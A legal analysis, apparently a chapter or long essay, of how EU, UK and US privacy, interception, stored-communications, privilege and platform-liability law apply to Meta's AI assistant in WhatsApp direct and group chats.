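The drafters of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive had telephone companies and internet providers in mind, and they took their definition of an electronic communications service from the telecoms law of the time. When the European Electronic Communications Code replaced that law on 21 December 2020, the definition expanded to include number-independent services such as WhatsApp. WhatsApp therefore came under the confidentiality rules without any amendment to the Directive.

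The better view is that the Directive applies to apps such as WhatsApp, although Knodel and colleagues still thought in 2025 that this was "not completely clear". The recitals of a 2026 regulation, which Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026) reproduces, state that messaging services came within the Directive on that date. The regulation also exempts some messaging companies from Article 5(1) for one purpose, and they would not need the exemption if the article did not bind them.

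Meta took the same view at the time. In December 2020, Salla, then the company's head of EU affairs, told users in *Changes to Facebook Messaging Services in Europe* that it was separating messaging data from its other systems, and that features that needed message content, such as polls, might be disrupted. Processing a group's messages with a language model requires much more explanation than running a poll.

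The ePrivacy Directive protects a message in transit, whatever receives it. A question typed into ChatGPT's own app travels over an internet connection, which is also an electronic communications service, so the internet provider is not allowed to read it. Meta AI is probably not a communications service itself, but messages sent to it are still protected on the way. What Meta does with them after they arrive is mainly a matter for the GDPR.

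### Is Meta the recipient of a direct chat?

A literal reading of Article 5(1) is a problem because only natural persons can be users. Meta would be a person "other than users" even when Tom writes to it, so it would need his consent to read his question. A bank would likewise need a customer's consent to open their email.

The drafters almost certainly did not mean this. Their definition of a communication uses the wider word "parties", and a company can be a party. Tapping and interception also involve other people's exchanges, and opening a letter addressed to you is not interception. Knodel and colleagues reach the same result from an engineering perspective. They define a third party as anyone other than the sender or the intended recipient, and they do not count the company behind a cloud assistant as a third party to a question a user asks it directly.

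The best objection concerns the word "intended". Meta both carries and receives Tom's message, but a user who believes that everything in WhatsApp is end-to-end encrypted may not intend to write to Meta. Knodel and colleagues criticise the notice that WhatsApp showed in November 2024 to people opening the assistant for the first time. In it, WhatsApp promised that "personal messages" are never sent to Meta, and a user might well consider a question about their health a personal message. Knodel and colleagues would prefer a notice that messages in this chat go to Meta without end-to-end encryption.

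Meta's claim to be the intended recipient of these messages would be much weaker if it hid that it receives them. WhatsApp now tells users on its privacy page that Meta receives what they send to the assistant, so the claim probably holds for anyone who has read that page. Too few users have read it, so the notice in the chat itself matters more.

Even a rightful recipient cannot do whatever it likes with a message. Meta may use questions from WhatsApp to train its models, and in early 2025 Knodel and colleagues found no way for users to opt out. Under the GDPR, Meta needs a legal basis for this use. It could ask for consent or rely on "legitimate interests", which lets a company process data without consent unless the rights of the people affected outweigh its interests. When Tom asks about insurance, he expects an answer, but it is less obvious that he expects his question to help train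 the next model.

When a user messages an outside assistant, the recipient is the company that runs it. Meta decrypts the message on that company's behalf and can keep it for up to 30 days. It could hardly call this storage necessary for delivery, which takes seconds. The better explanation is that Meta acts for the recipient, like an outside firm that opens a company's post. On that explanation, Meta may not read the messages for its own purposes, just as the firm may not read the post for its own.

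### Can Tom consent for the rest of the group?

When Tom tags the assistant, he chooses to send his question to Meta as well as to his friends Ines, Maya and Jakub. Meta is therefore a recipient of the message and does not need the friends' consent to read it, because confidentiality law does not give one recipient of a message a veto over the others.

Suppose instead that Maya writes to her friends that she will be in hospital next week and cannot move her bicycle, and Tom shares her message with the assistant. A defender of Meta would point out that the message had already arrived, and that Article 5(1) guards against eavesdroppers, not indiscreet friends. Tom could read the message aloud to his sister without intercepting anything. A rule requiring everyone's consent would also apply to a person who forwards a friend's message to a plumber.

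The case against starts from the plural "the users concerned" in Article 5(1). *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) develops it in discussing the ePrivacy Regulation, which the Commission proposed in 2017 to replace the Directive and withdrew in 2025. The study argues that a provider should need the consent of all end-users before it processes their communications, unless another exception applies. A recipient who agrees to have their mail analysed does not consent for the sender, and merely contacting someone is not consent either. The study cites the EU's data protection authorities, who took the same view of analysis for a provider's own commercial benefit.

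This argument is convincing for a provider that analyses everything passing through its service. It would also apply to an assistant that followed the whole group chat to be ready to answer, because Meta would then be reading messages between other people, and Tom's agreement would cover only his own messages. The argument is weaker for a single message that Tom picks out, because he discloses it, not the carrier. Meta AI complies with Article 5(1) because it sees only messages that users pick out in this way or that mention it.

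An assistant could also be a standing member of a group. Anyone who writes there after seeing its name in the member list is also writing to the assistant, so its provider would again be a recipient. This applies only if people see the name. Mentioning the assistant on a settings page would not make its provider an intended recipient, and the GDPR does not accept silence as consent.

Some group administrators favour a stricter rule than the law seems to impose. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026) explored whether WhatsApp group administrators would let Meta AI read group content to help draft rules. Many were open to the idea but felt they had no right to decide alone, and they wanted members to give explicit, revocable consent. They were less concerned about Meta AI reading the group's size, purpose or description. These attitudes don't change Article 5(1), but they have some relevance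 under the GDPR, which takes people's reasonable expectations into account when a company relies on legitimate interests.

### The other members' data under the GDPR

Maya's message about the hospital remains her personal data after Tom shares it. The GDPR exempts Tom because his activity is purely personal, but Meta needs a legal basis for processing data about someone who never addressed the assistant. Tom's consent does not provide one because, as Knodel and colleagues point out, a person cannot consent for another without legal authority to represent them.

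Legitimate interests might be enough to justify processing a message about bicycles. But a hospital stay is health data, which the GDPR generally allows companies to process only with explicit consent or under a short list of exceptions that does not include legitimate interests. Meta cannot know in advance which kind of message Tom will share. Every cloud chatbot has this problem, since people often ask about their relatives and colleagues. The problem is worse in a messaging app, because users can share the other person's exact words with one tap.

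Confidentiality law does not help Peter Marsh, because nobody intercepted his messages. The GDPR is more useful to him because it requires personal data to be accurate, gives him rights to see and correct data about him, and allows companies to process data about criminal convictions only under official control or where the law specifically authorises it. An invented conviction is hard to defend under any of these rules. But Marsh would first have to find out that the assistant's reply exists, and then help Meta find it in a chat he is not in.

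### Is a private summary an interception?

When a user asks Meta's assistant to summarize forty messages, the assistant processes text that friends wrote to the user, not to Meta. If the model runs on the user's phone, it is hard to find an interception, because the messages have already arrived and no other person receives them.

Article 5(3), the rule behind cookie banners, is more relevant here. It requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or gains access to information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. Maya requested the summary, and the rule requires only her consent, not her friends'. The exception fits less well when the maker turns a feature on by default. Knodel and colleagues note that Apple's AI features were off by default at launch but on by default by iOS 18.3. Apple could still argue that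 it gains no access to anything if the text never leaves the phone.

If the assistant runs in a secure enclave, the messages leave the phone and go to a machine that Meta owns. One of Meta's arguments is that this is not interception because WhatsApp has already delivered the messages, and Maya's phone then sends copies at her request, much as she might hand her letters to a secretary. The Commission's withdrawn proposal would have stated in a recital that the ban on interception ends when the addressee receives the message. The Directive contains no such sentence, although its definition of a communication as information "exchanged or conveyed" suggests the same limit.

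Meta also argues that nobody at the company learns anything, but EU law does not accept that processing by a machine is harmless to confidentiality. When messaging companies automatically compare users' pictures with a database of known child abuse images, no employee sees the pictures that fail to match. The 2026 regulation still treats such scanning as an interference with the privacy of all the service's users, and companies need a special exemption from Article 5(1) to do it. Meta therefore cannot defend the enclave merely by arguing that only software handles the text.

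A scanner runs on the provider's behalf and sends it the results, whereas the summary goes to Maya and the enclave keeps nothing. On those facts, the enclave is more like an extension of her phone than a wiretap. That would change if Meta kept a copy, used the summaries to choose advertisements, or summarised messages on its servers before delivering them.

A strict court could still reach the opposite conclusion. Article 5(1) lists storage as a violation whether or not anyone looks at what is stored, and the enclave briefly holds the text. If that counted as storage, Meta would need the consent of all four friends, but today it asks only Maya. The timing argument makes this outcome unlikely, but that argument has not been tested much. Knodel and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that AI processing of end-to-end encrypted data had not yet come up in legal proceedings.

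### What Knodel and colleagues recommend

Their paper, published in December 2024 and revised in March 2025, makes four recommendations that together go beyond what Article 5(1) clearly requires of companies.

1. **Training.** Companies should not train a model that many people share on end-to-end encrypted messages. A model's answers depend on its training data, so other users could receive text derived from private messages, and a skilled attacker might extract the messages themselves. Techniques that limit how much a model reveals do not solve this, because reducing the leak to nothing means leaving the messages out.
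2. **Processing.** The model should run on the user's device where possible. If it runs elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use the content, and the company should use it only to fulfil that user's request.
3. **Disclosure.** A company should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if, by default, a third party uses the content of any conversation. In the United States, Zoom settled with the Federal Trade Commission after advertising end-to-end encryption that it did not provide for all calls.
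4. **Consent.** Assistants should be off until a user turns them on, and companies should ask again from time to time. If users do nothing, their encryption then stays as it was. This also protects other people, since a journalist or dissident attracts less attention on an app where everyone's messages are encrypted.

The paper does not accept enclaves as end-to-end encryption, because their security depends on hardware as well as the mathematics of the encryption. Christakis and Swire judge enclaves more favourably, but both positions allow a company to offer summaries through an enclave. In practice, they disagree about how the company may describe them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who discussed the paper on his blog, was more concerned about whom an assistant will work for once it can read everything on a phone, which running the model locally does not settle.

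Meta presented Private Processing after the paper appeared, and the system meets many of the paper's requirements. It is weak on group consent, because Maya can still turn on summaries without asking her friends.

### What data protection authorities have said

The regulatory disputes that Knodel and colleagues surveyed concerned public posts, not private messages. In June 2024 Ireland's data protection authority raised concerns about Meta's plan to train Meta AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The privacy group NOYB had filed complaints in eleven countries. Britain's regulator let a similar plan resume after Meta made it easier to object, but did not formally approve it. Brazil's regulator suspended Meta's new privacy policy, then lifted the suspension after Meta changed how it informed people.

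In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued an opinion on AI models that stressed transparency and users' reasonable expectations when companies rely on legitimate interests. None of these interventions dealt with messaging data, but if regulators demanded clear notice and an easy way to object before Meta could train AI on public posts, they are unlikely to ask for less for private chats.

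The rules may change. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend both the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council wants to streamline AI training and modernise the rules on cookies, while keeping the GDPR's definition of personal data. Easier rules on training could help Meta justify learning from questions that people ask Meta AI, but they would not make Meta a party to the rest of the group's conversation.

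### Why British law gives a different answer

The United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 defines a communication without requiring two parties. Section 261 includes signals that impart anything "between persons, between a person and a thing or between things". Tom's question to Meta AI is therefore a communication even if only a machine receives it. An exchange between Ines's agent and Jakub's agent also counts, although it fits the EU's definitions badly.

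The Act also defines a telecommunications service widely, including services that help people create, manage or store communications that a telecommunications system may carry. An assistant that drafts Maya's reply fits this definition quite naturally, so its provider could count as a telecommunications operator and become subject to the government's powers over such companies. In Germany, by contrast, the regulator does not class chatbots as telecoms services, so the provider would avoid the interception duties that telecoms providers have.

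British law, however, defines interception more narrowly. Under section 4, a person intercepts a message by interfering with or monitoring the system in a way that makes the content available to someone other than the sender or intended recipient, whether the message is in transmission or stored in the system. This test is explicit in the Act, while the Directive leaves it to interpretation. Under it, Meta does not intercept Tom's messages when he addresses the assistant, and it probably does not intercept Maya's in the enclave either. If the design works as Meta describes, no person gets access to her messages, and the Act has no separate ban on storage that would cover the few seconds they spend there.

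Section 44 requires both the sender and the intended recipient to consent to an interception, unless a separate surveillance authorisation is in place. If Meta began reading the whole chat in transit, a British court would therefore be no more willing than a continental one to let Tom consent on behalf of Ines and Jakub.

### The exemption for child abuse scanning

Some messaging companies had been voluntarily searching users' messages for child sexual abuse material. They lost their legal basis for this in December 2020, when the Directive began to cover them, and Salla acknowledged in a statement that the new rules prohibited such searches. In July 2021 the EU adopted Regulation 2021/1232, which temporarily exempted these companies from Article 5(1) and from the rules on traffic data for this purpose alone.

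That regulation expired on 3 April 2026. The EU had already extended it once, and the Commission proposed two more years, but Parliament rejected the proposal on 26 March, according to Europalov. After almost four months without an exemption, a successor, Regulation 2026/1881, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 28 July. It applies until 3 April 2028.

The successor's final text, published by the Council of the EU, excludes communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied", so messages between people on WhatsApp are outside the exemption. On 9 July, Parliament adopted the amendment that added this exclusion (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026).

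Neither regulation was likely to cover chats with an assistant, because both apply only to number-independent interpersonal communications services and an assistant is probably not one. The assistant's provider hardly needs the exemption anyway, since Article 5(1) restrains outsiders. It does not stop Meta from checking what people send to Meta AI for signs of abuse, although the GDPR still governs how Meta does so. A provider may therefore check a person's questions to its assistant in ways that EU law would not allow if the person sent the same words to a friend.

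If a court classified the assistant as an interpersonal communications service, the exemption would be hard to apply to it. Technology that scans text must detect only patterns pointing to possible abuse and must not be able to deduce what the message is about, but a language model processes the meaning of a request to decide whether to refuse it. The encryption exclusion would also be hard to apply. An ordinary Meta AI chat would fall within the exemption, while the status of Incognito Chat would depend on whether encryption between a phone and an enclave counts as end-to-end. When Tom mentions the assistant in a group chat, his question reaches his friends with end-to-end encryption but reaches Meta without it.

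Parliament and the Council are still negotiating a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in 2022. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reported on 1 December that the negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the law. They had not settled whether companies may search for previously unknown images and for adults grooming children, or whether a judge must approve targeted searches. The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If the permanent law also covers only interpersonal communications services, its scanning rules will not apply to the assistant.

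## Is the assistant a party or an eavesdropper under US wiretap law?

Like the European confidentiality rules, American wiretap law is based on the idea that participants in a conversation may know its content and outsiders may not. It differs on whose consent an outsider needs. Federal law requires only one participant's consent, while California requires everyone's. California judges also disagree about when a company that handles a conversation for someone else counts as an outsider.

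Meta is a party to whatever a person writes to Meta AI, so Tom has little basis for a wiretap claim when Meta reads his question about the garage. Cases are harder when Meta handles words that someone addressed to a friend or another business. In California, the outcome of those cases depends largely on whether the provider may train its models on the chat and whether it can read the chat at all.

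### Whose consent counts

Congress passed the federal Wiretap Act in 1968 and extended it to electronic messages in 1986. The Act forbids intercepting a communication, which means acquiring its contents with a device. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has interpreted this to cover only acquisition during transmission.

The Act exempts a party to the communication and anyone with one party's prior consent. This exemption does not apply if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). The crime or tort must be independent of the interception itself, as Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*. The Act also excludes from its definition of an intercepting device any equipment that a communications provider uses in the ordinary course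 of its business.

California's Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter. Lawmakers passed it in 1967 in response to new eavesdropping devices, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026). Section 631 prohibits tapping a line, and prohibits reading a message in transit without the consent of all parties. Using what one learns that way, or helping someone else do it, is a further violation. Section 632 prohibits using a device to record or eavesdrop on a confidential conversation without everyone's consent.

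*Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (N.D. Cal. 2025) relies on two older California decisions that explain who counts as a party under section 631. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), the court found no violation when a man recorded his own telephone conversation, because a party's listening is never a secret from the other party. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman let someone else listen in on a call with her former husband, and the California Supreme Court held that he could sue the listener. The court distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from letting an unannounced listener, whether a person or a machine, hear it live. Under the federal Act, the woman's consent would have been enough.

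Section 632 can also apply to a party who secretly records a call. It has less effect on written chats, because it does not protect conversations that the parties may reasonably expect someone to record, and everyone in a WhatsApp group knows the messages stay on the members' phones.

Lawyers bring these cases as class actions because of the damages available. Federal law allows the greater of $10,000 or $100 a day, and California allows $5,000 per violation, according to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*.

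### Tape recorder or eavesdropper

Most companies buy their software for handling conversations from a vendor, and the vendor's servers receive what customers say. Courts have developed two main tests for whether the vendor is an eavesdropper.

*Graham v. Noom* (2021) established the extension test. Noom, a weight-loss app, used a tool from FullStory that let it replay visitors' keystrokes and clicks on its website. The court compared the tool to the tape recorder in *Rogers*. FullStory stored the data so that Noom could analyse it, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that FullStory used the data itself. The court therefore treated FullStory as an extension of Noom, which was a party to the communications.

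*Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) concerned similar software, but the judge applied a capability test, under which a vendor is a third party if it can use the recordings for its own purposes. He reasoned that Section 631 already punishes the use of intercepted information in a separate clause, which would add nothing if a plaintiff had to show use just to prove the interception. He also noted that the court in *Ribas* had not considered what the listener meant to do with the conversation.

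The capability test follows the statute's wording more closely, but it may cover too much, including ordinary outsourcing, because nearly every company that processes text on its own servers could read it. The extension test avoids that problem, but it makes liability depend on what a vendor does inside its own systems, which customers can rarely find out. Some judges ask only whether the vendor is a separate legal entity, an approach the *Taylor* court found less helpful.

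*Ambriz v. Google* shows how much the choice of test can matter. People who had phoned Verizon, Hulu and other companies sued over Google's contact-centre AI, according to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws*. The software can talk to callers and send transcripts to a human agent. Google argued that it only supplied a tool and did not train its models on the calls. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the court refused to dismiss the case in February 2025. Under the capability test, it was enough that Google could use the data, even if it had not. Google's argument would have been much stronger under the extension test.

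In *Taylor*, the vendor's advertising helped the plaintiff. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a pizza, and an automated voice answered in the restaurant's name. The voice system belonged to ConverseNow, which advertised on its website that the system improved by processing millions of live conversations a month. ConverseNow argued that it was a tool of Domino's, and also that it was a party because the calls reached its servers. Judge Susan Illston rejected both arguments in August 2025 because Taylor had called Domino's and believed she was talking to Domino's, and because ConverseNow could use her call for its own purposes. Taylor also alleged that ConverseNow did use it that way, so her claim might have survived the extension test too.

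Under the capability test, a plaintiff still has to describe the capability. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a case about chat software, the court adopted the test in 2023 but found the allegations not detailed enough. In 2024 it let the claim proceed after the plaintiffs added details about how Salesforce used the chats to train its AI.

All these decisions were about whether a case could go ahead, and the courts assumed that the plaintiffs' facts were true. No appeals court has chosen between the tests. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, an unpublished decision about a website chat tool, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Converse but declined to decide whether the California Act covers such chats, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Chatbots* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* (2026) concluded in February that only an appellate ruling or new legislation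 was likely to settle the law.

California's September 2026 reform of its Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) leaves private claims under section 631, the wiretapping provision, in place. The reform ends private lawsuits over websites and apps under the Act's rules on devices that log who contacts whom, according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026). Governor Newsom's signing letter urged the legislature to revisit other parts of the Act. In *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) take this to mean section 631.

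### AI notetakers and the meaning of consent

Otter.ai's assistant, which joins online meetings and transcribes them, is the nearest equivalent to an AI that listens to a whole group chat. Justin Brewer, the lead plaintiff in the suit against the company, never had an Otter account, but another participant's bot recorded him. Otter argued that it acted for the meeting's host and so could not be an outsider.

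Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims proceed on 13 August 2026. Otter could plausibly be an eavesdropper under California law because the plaintiffs alleged that it kept the conversations to develop its own models, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). The federal claim was harder to make because the host had consented. But O'Connell reports that the judge also found it plausible that Otter had recorded the meetings for a tortious purpose, which would remove the protection of one-party consent.

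If other courts agree, training could make one person's consent ineffective even under federal law. A federal court in Illinois had taken a narrower view in January 2026, in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*. RingCentral, a phone company, used AI to transcribe and analyse calls to dental clinics, and a patient sued under the federal Act alone. The court dismissed the claim because RingCentral was using the software in the ordinary course of its business. According to Inside Class Actions, a law firm's blog, the court considered improving the AI with call data at least incidental to providing the service, and therefore part of that business.

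The rulings concern different exceptions, so they do not directly contradict each other. They suggest that a communications company with AI built into its service has a better federal defence than a company whose bot joins someone else's call. That would favour Meta, which runs WhatsApp and supplies its assistant. But Meta would have difficulty because people can use WhatsApp without the assistant, whereas AI call analysis was central to RingCentral's product.

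Only one of these rulings concerns an assistant built into a messaging service. In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that Google had switched on Gemini by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, after previously asking people to opt in. In July 2026 the court dismissed the suit without deciding whether Gemini was an eavesdropper. Federal courts hear only people who have suffered a concrete harm, and the plaintiffs had alleged what Gemini could read but not what it had actually read. They could also protect themselves by turning the feature off. Wen, a lawyer who wrote about the decision, takes it to mean that plaintiffs in general must allege what an AI tool actually did. The *Thele* plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

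This requirement weakens the capability test in practice. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) traces the problem to *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that routine tracking of a website visitor was not a concrete harm unless it collected something private or embarrassing. A vendor might count as a third party because of its capabilities and still win because it had not used them. The Otter plaintiffs met the requirement by alleging that the company had recorded and kept their conversations. State courts can be less demanding, which may be why a recent plaintiff sued SoundHound, another maker of restaurant phone agents, in a California court under state law only.

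### Applying the tests to the assistant

The extension and capability tests matter only when the provider handles a conversation on behalf of one of the parties. They give different answers depending on what the provider can do with the text.

| Provider's access to the chat | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it and trains on it | Third party | Third party |
| Could read it, but does not use it for itself | Extension of the customer | Third party |
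| Cannot read it | Extension of the customer | Probably an extension of the customer |

In a direct chat, Tom addresses his question to Meta, so Meta is a party and neither test applies. It does not matter that a computer receives the question, or that Meta trains on it. Recent suits against other chatbots accept that the company running the chatbot is a party. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* reports that the plaintiff in one suit treats OpenAI as the intended recipient and objects that trackers on the ChatGPT site sent users' questions to Meta and Google. Meta could similarly be liable for helping an eavesdropper if it let another company copy Tom's questions as he typed them.

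As under European law, Meta is a recipient of any group message that mentions its assistant. If Tom later shares Maya's message about going into hospital with the assistant, the distinction in *Ribas* protects Meta because Tom is repeating a message he has already received.

An assistant that followed the whole group would be in Otter's position. Tom's consent would normally be enough under federal law, though a court that accepted the tortious-purpose argument could find it insufficient if Meta trained on the chat. In California, Meta would also need consent from Ines, Maya and Jakub. Showing the assistant in the member list might establish their consent, since *Ribas* concerned an unannounced listener. By contrast, the complaint against Granola, another notetaker, alleges that the company advertises the absence of a visible bot as an advantage.

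Maya asks for a private summary of forty messages that her friends sent to her, not to Meta. Software that runs entirely on her phone is much like a tape recorder, because its maker receives nothing. If Meta summarised the messages on ordinary servers and trained on them, it would be a third party under both tests.

The secure enclave falls between these two, because Meta's data centre processes the messages but Meta cannot read them. In *Ambriz*, Google's assurance that it did not train on calls was no defence, because it could have done so. A design that prevents the provider from reading the text should be a defence, which gives companies a legal reason to build enclaves rather than just rewrite their privacy policies. A plaintiff could answer that Meta writes the enclave's software and might change it, but that argument depends on a future capability, and a court that followed *Thele*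 would ask what Meta had actually read.

Meta could also reuse its argument from European law that WhatsApp has already delivered the messages, because US interception rules cover only messages in transit.

Suppose Tom writes to his insurer on WhatsApp and a chatbot replies. The insurer is the other party to the conversation, and Meta handles the message on the insurer's behalf. Under the extension test, Meta is an extension of the insurer if it only decrypts, forwards and briefly stores the text. Under the capability test, Meta could be a third party, because it can read the text and its contract is the main thing stopping it from using the text for itself.

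The best claim arises when the insurer lets Meta's own AI answer, because WhatsApp says that Meta uses those chats to improve its AI. Tom sees the insurer's name at the top of the chat, much as Eliza Taylor heard the name Domino's. Meta would argue that WhatsApp tells users such chats are not end-to-end encrypted, but a court might not find that specific enough. In the SoundHound case, the caller heard that the restaurant would record the call, and she argues that this did not tell her an AI company would receive it and use it for its own purposes. Federal law would probably still protect Meta, because the insurer has consented.

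In 2026, a group of WhatsApp users from five countries, citing anonymous whistleblowers, alleged that Meta employees could read ordinary chats between people despite the encryption, according to the National Law Review. If that were true, Meta could not call itself a party to those chats. The judge dismissed the suit in July for lack of detail but let the plaintiffs amend it, according to The Next Web's *Meta wins dismissal of WhatsApp privacy suit as judge questions whistleblower detail*. In August, Meta asked the court to dismiss the amended version permanently.

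### What the government can demand

The Wiretap Act protects messages on their way. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects many of those that a company holds afterwards, and it divides providers into two kinds:

- An **electronic communication service** lets its users send or receive messages, as an email provider does. Despite the name, this is not the EU telecoms category.
- A **remote computing service** offers the public storage or processing over a network, as a cloud backup company does.

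One company can be both an electronic communication service and a remote computing service. WhatsApp is the first when it delivers Maya's message to Jakub. The assistant more naturally fits the second, since Tom sends text to Meta's computers for processing and gets a result. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI companies are at least one of the two and that the Act protects both a user's questions and the model's replies. She rejects the objection that nobody is at the other end, because courts have for over twenty years treated a person's exchanges with a website as electronic communications.

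The Act requires a remote computing service to protect content only if the service holds it solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access it for other services. If Meta's terms let it train on the questions Tom asks in an ordinary Meta AI chat, the government could argue that those questions fall outside this protection.

The Act also lets a provider disclose a message with the consent of its intended recipient. Meta's best defence against a wiretap claim is that it is the intended recipient of what Tom writes to the assistant. Read literally, the Act would then let Meta consent to its own disclosure, much as a person who receives a letter may show it to the police. Courts would have good reason to resist this reading, because it would leave the users of every chatbot with little protection under the Act. But if a company argues in one court that it is a party, prosecutors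 may quote that argument in another court.

If the Act does apply, what the police need depends on what they want:

- **Contents.** A warrant, which requires probable cause. The Act allows weaker orders for some stored content, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large providers generally insist on one.
- **Basic account details**, such as a name, phone number and times of use. A subpoena is enough.
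- **Other records about the account.** A court order, for which investigators must present specific facts.
- **Future chats, as they happen.** A wiretap order, which is harder to obtain than an ordinary warrant.

Federal investigators have so far used warrants to get chatbot conversations. Homeland Security agents in Maine obtained one for a ChatGPT user's data, citing the parts of the Act that cover both kinds of provider, and the FBI served another on xAI for a suspect's conversations with Grok. Pfefferkorn treats the Maine warrant as a concession that the Act applies, but acknowledges that the agent may have reused a standard form. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

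Pfefferkorn is more concerned about reverse-prompt warrants, which seek the identity of everyone who asked an AI a particular question. If someone broke into Peter Marsh's garage, the police might ask Meta for every account that had mentioned him to the assistant, and Tom would be on the list. The nearest precedent is the geofence warrant, which seeks every phone that was near a crime scene. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that geofence warrants are unconstitutional general warrants. Before the Supreme Court heard a geofence case, *Chatrie*, Pfefferkorn wrote that she doubted any outcome would settle the question for AI. She recalls that geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them.

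### A provider with nothing to hand over

Meta has made a similar choice with Incognito Chat. Christakis and Swire point out that a company "cannot be compelled to produce what does not exist on its servers". Investigators could learn that someone made a request, but not what it was about. Ordinary "temporary" chats protect users much less, since OpenAI can keep them for up to thirty days and must hand them over if a valid order arrives in that time. Investigators can also obtain exchanges that a user reports to Meta and anything the user has copied or photographed.

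Whether governments should accept AI chats that Meta itself cannot read is a new version of an old argument about encrypted messaging, and Christakis and Swire set out both sides. The debate could be new because Meta runs one end of the conversation. A state that wants access would be asking the company to remain able to read exchanges with its own product, not to expose other people's messages. On the other side, the company has again decided to make content unreadable to itself, users have again chosen the protected service, and unprotected ones are still available. On that view, the question is still whether access to a few suspects' chats justifies reducing everyone else's privacy and security. Christakis and Swire think police warnings about encryption tend to exaggerate, because investigators now have so much other evidence, such as location records and cloud backups.

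US law gives the government little power to make companies design their services so that conversations can be read. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police can tap them, but it exempts information services, the category that best fits Meta AI. Meta could still choose a readable design voluntarily. In the same week that it announced Incognito Chat, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for direct messages on Instagram.

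### Are chats with an assistant privileged?

A person's conversations with their lawyer or doctor are privileged, so a court generally cannot force either to reveal them, but conversations with an AI assistant have no such privilege of their own. In the *New York Times* copyright suit against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to give the other side 20 million ChatGPT conversations, nearly all from people with no part in the case. According to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), the demand later grew by another 108 million, with identifying details removed. A Blockworks newsletter reports that Judge Sidney Stein reasoned that chatbot users, unlike people whose phones the police tap, had voluntarily disclosed their words to the company. This argument depends on treating OpenAI as a party to the conversation.

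In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in early 2026, a criminal defendant had asked Anthropic's Claude about his defence, and agents found the results when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, covered them. Claude is not a lawyer, and the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality, according to justnice's *Your AI Chats Can Be Used Against You* (2026). The defendant had also acted without instructions from his lawyers. The judge suggested that if they had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent.

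In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan reached a different result on work product for a plaintiff who had no lawyer. The court treated ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, so typing into it did not disclose anything to an opponent. This reasoning is close to the extension test, while *Heppner* treats using the assistant as telling the company behind it. Christakis considers the work-product question unsettled.

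Suppose Marsh learns of the accusation and Tom asks Meta AI whether he could be sued for what his friends read. That exchange is probably not privileged, and if Marsh sued Tom, he could ask him to produce it. Getting it from Meta would be harder, because courts generally hold that the Stored Communications Act bars providers from disclosing users' messages in response to a private litigant's subpoena. If Marsh sued Meta, he could argue that the reply was the company's own statement rather than a customer's message. Using Incognito Chat would strengthen Tom's argument that he expected confidentiality, but he still would not have been talking to a lawyer.

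## Is the assistant a hosting service under the Digital Services Act?

Interception and confidentiality laws govern whether Meta may read what Tom writes, but in the EU, liability for unlawful content in the chat depends first on the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). The Act shields companies that carry or store content supplied by others. As a host, Meta is probably protected for much of what users type into Meta AI, but almost certainly not for what Meta AI writes back, including the invented conviction of Peter Marsh.

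### Conduit, caching and hosting

The Act covers only "intermediary services". Article 3(g) recognises three kinds, and each has its own exemption from liability. (The Act calls a user a "recipient of the service", a term that includes companies.)

| Service | What it does | When the provider is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit | Transmits information that a user provides, or gives access to a network | Article 4: it does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or choose or modify the information |
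| Caching | Transmits a user's information and stores it briefly, only to pass it on to other users more efficiently | Article 5: it does not modify the information, respects the rules on access and updating, and quickly removes its copy once it knows that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered removal |
| Hosting | Stores information that a user provides, at that user's request | Article 6: it does not know of the illegal content, or acts quickly to remove or block it once it does |

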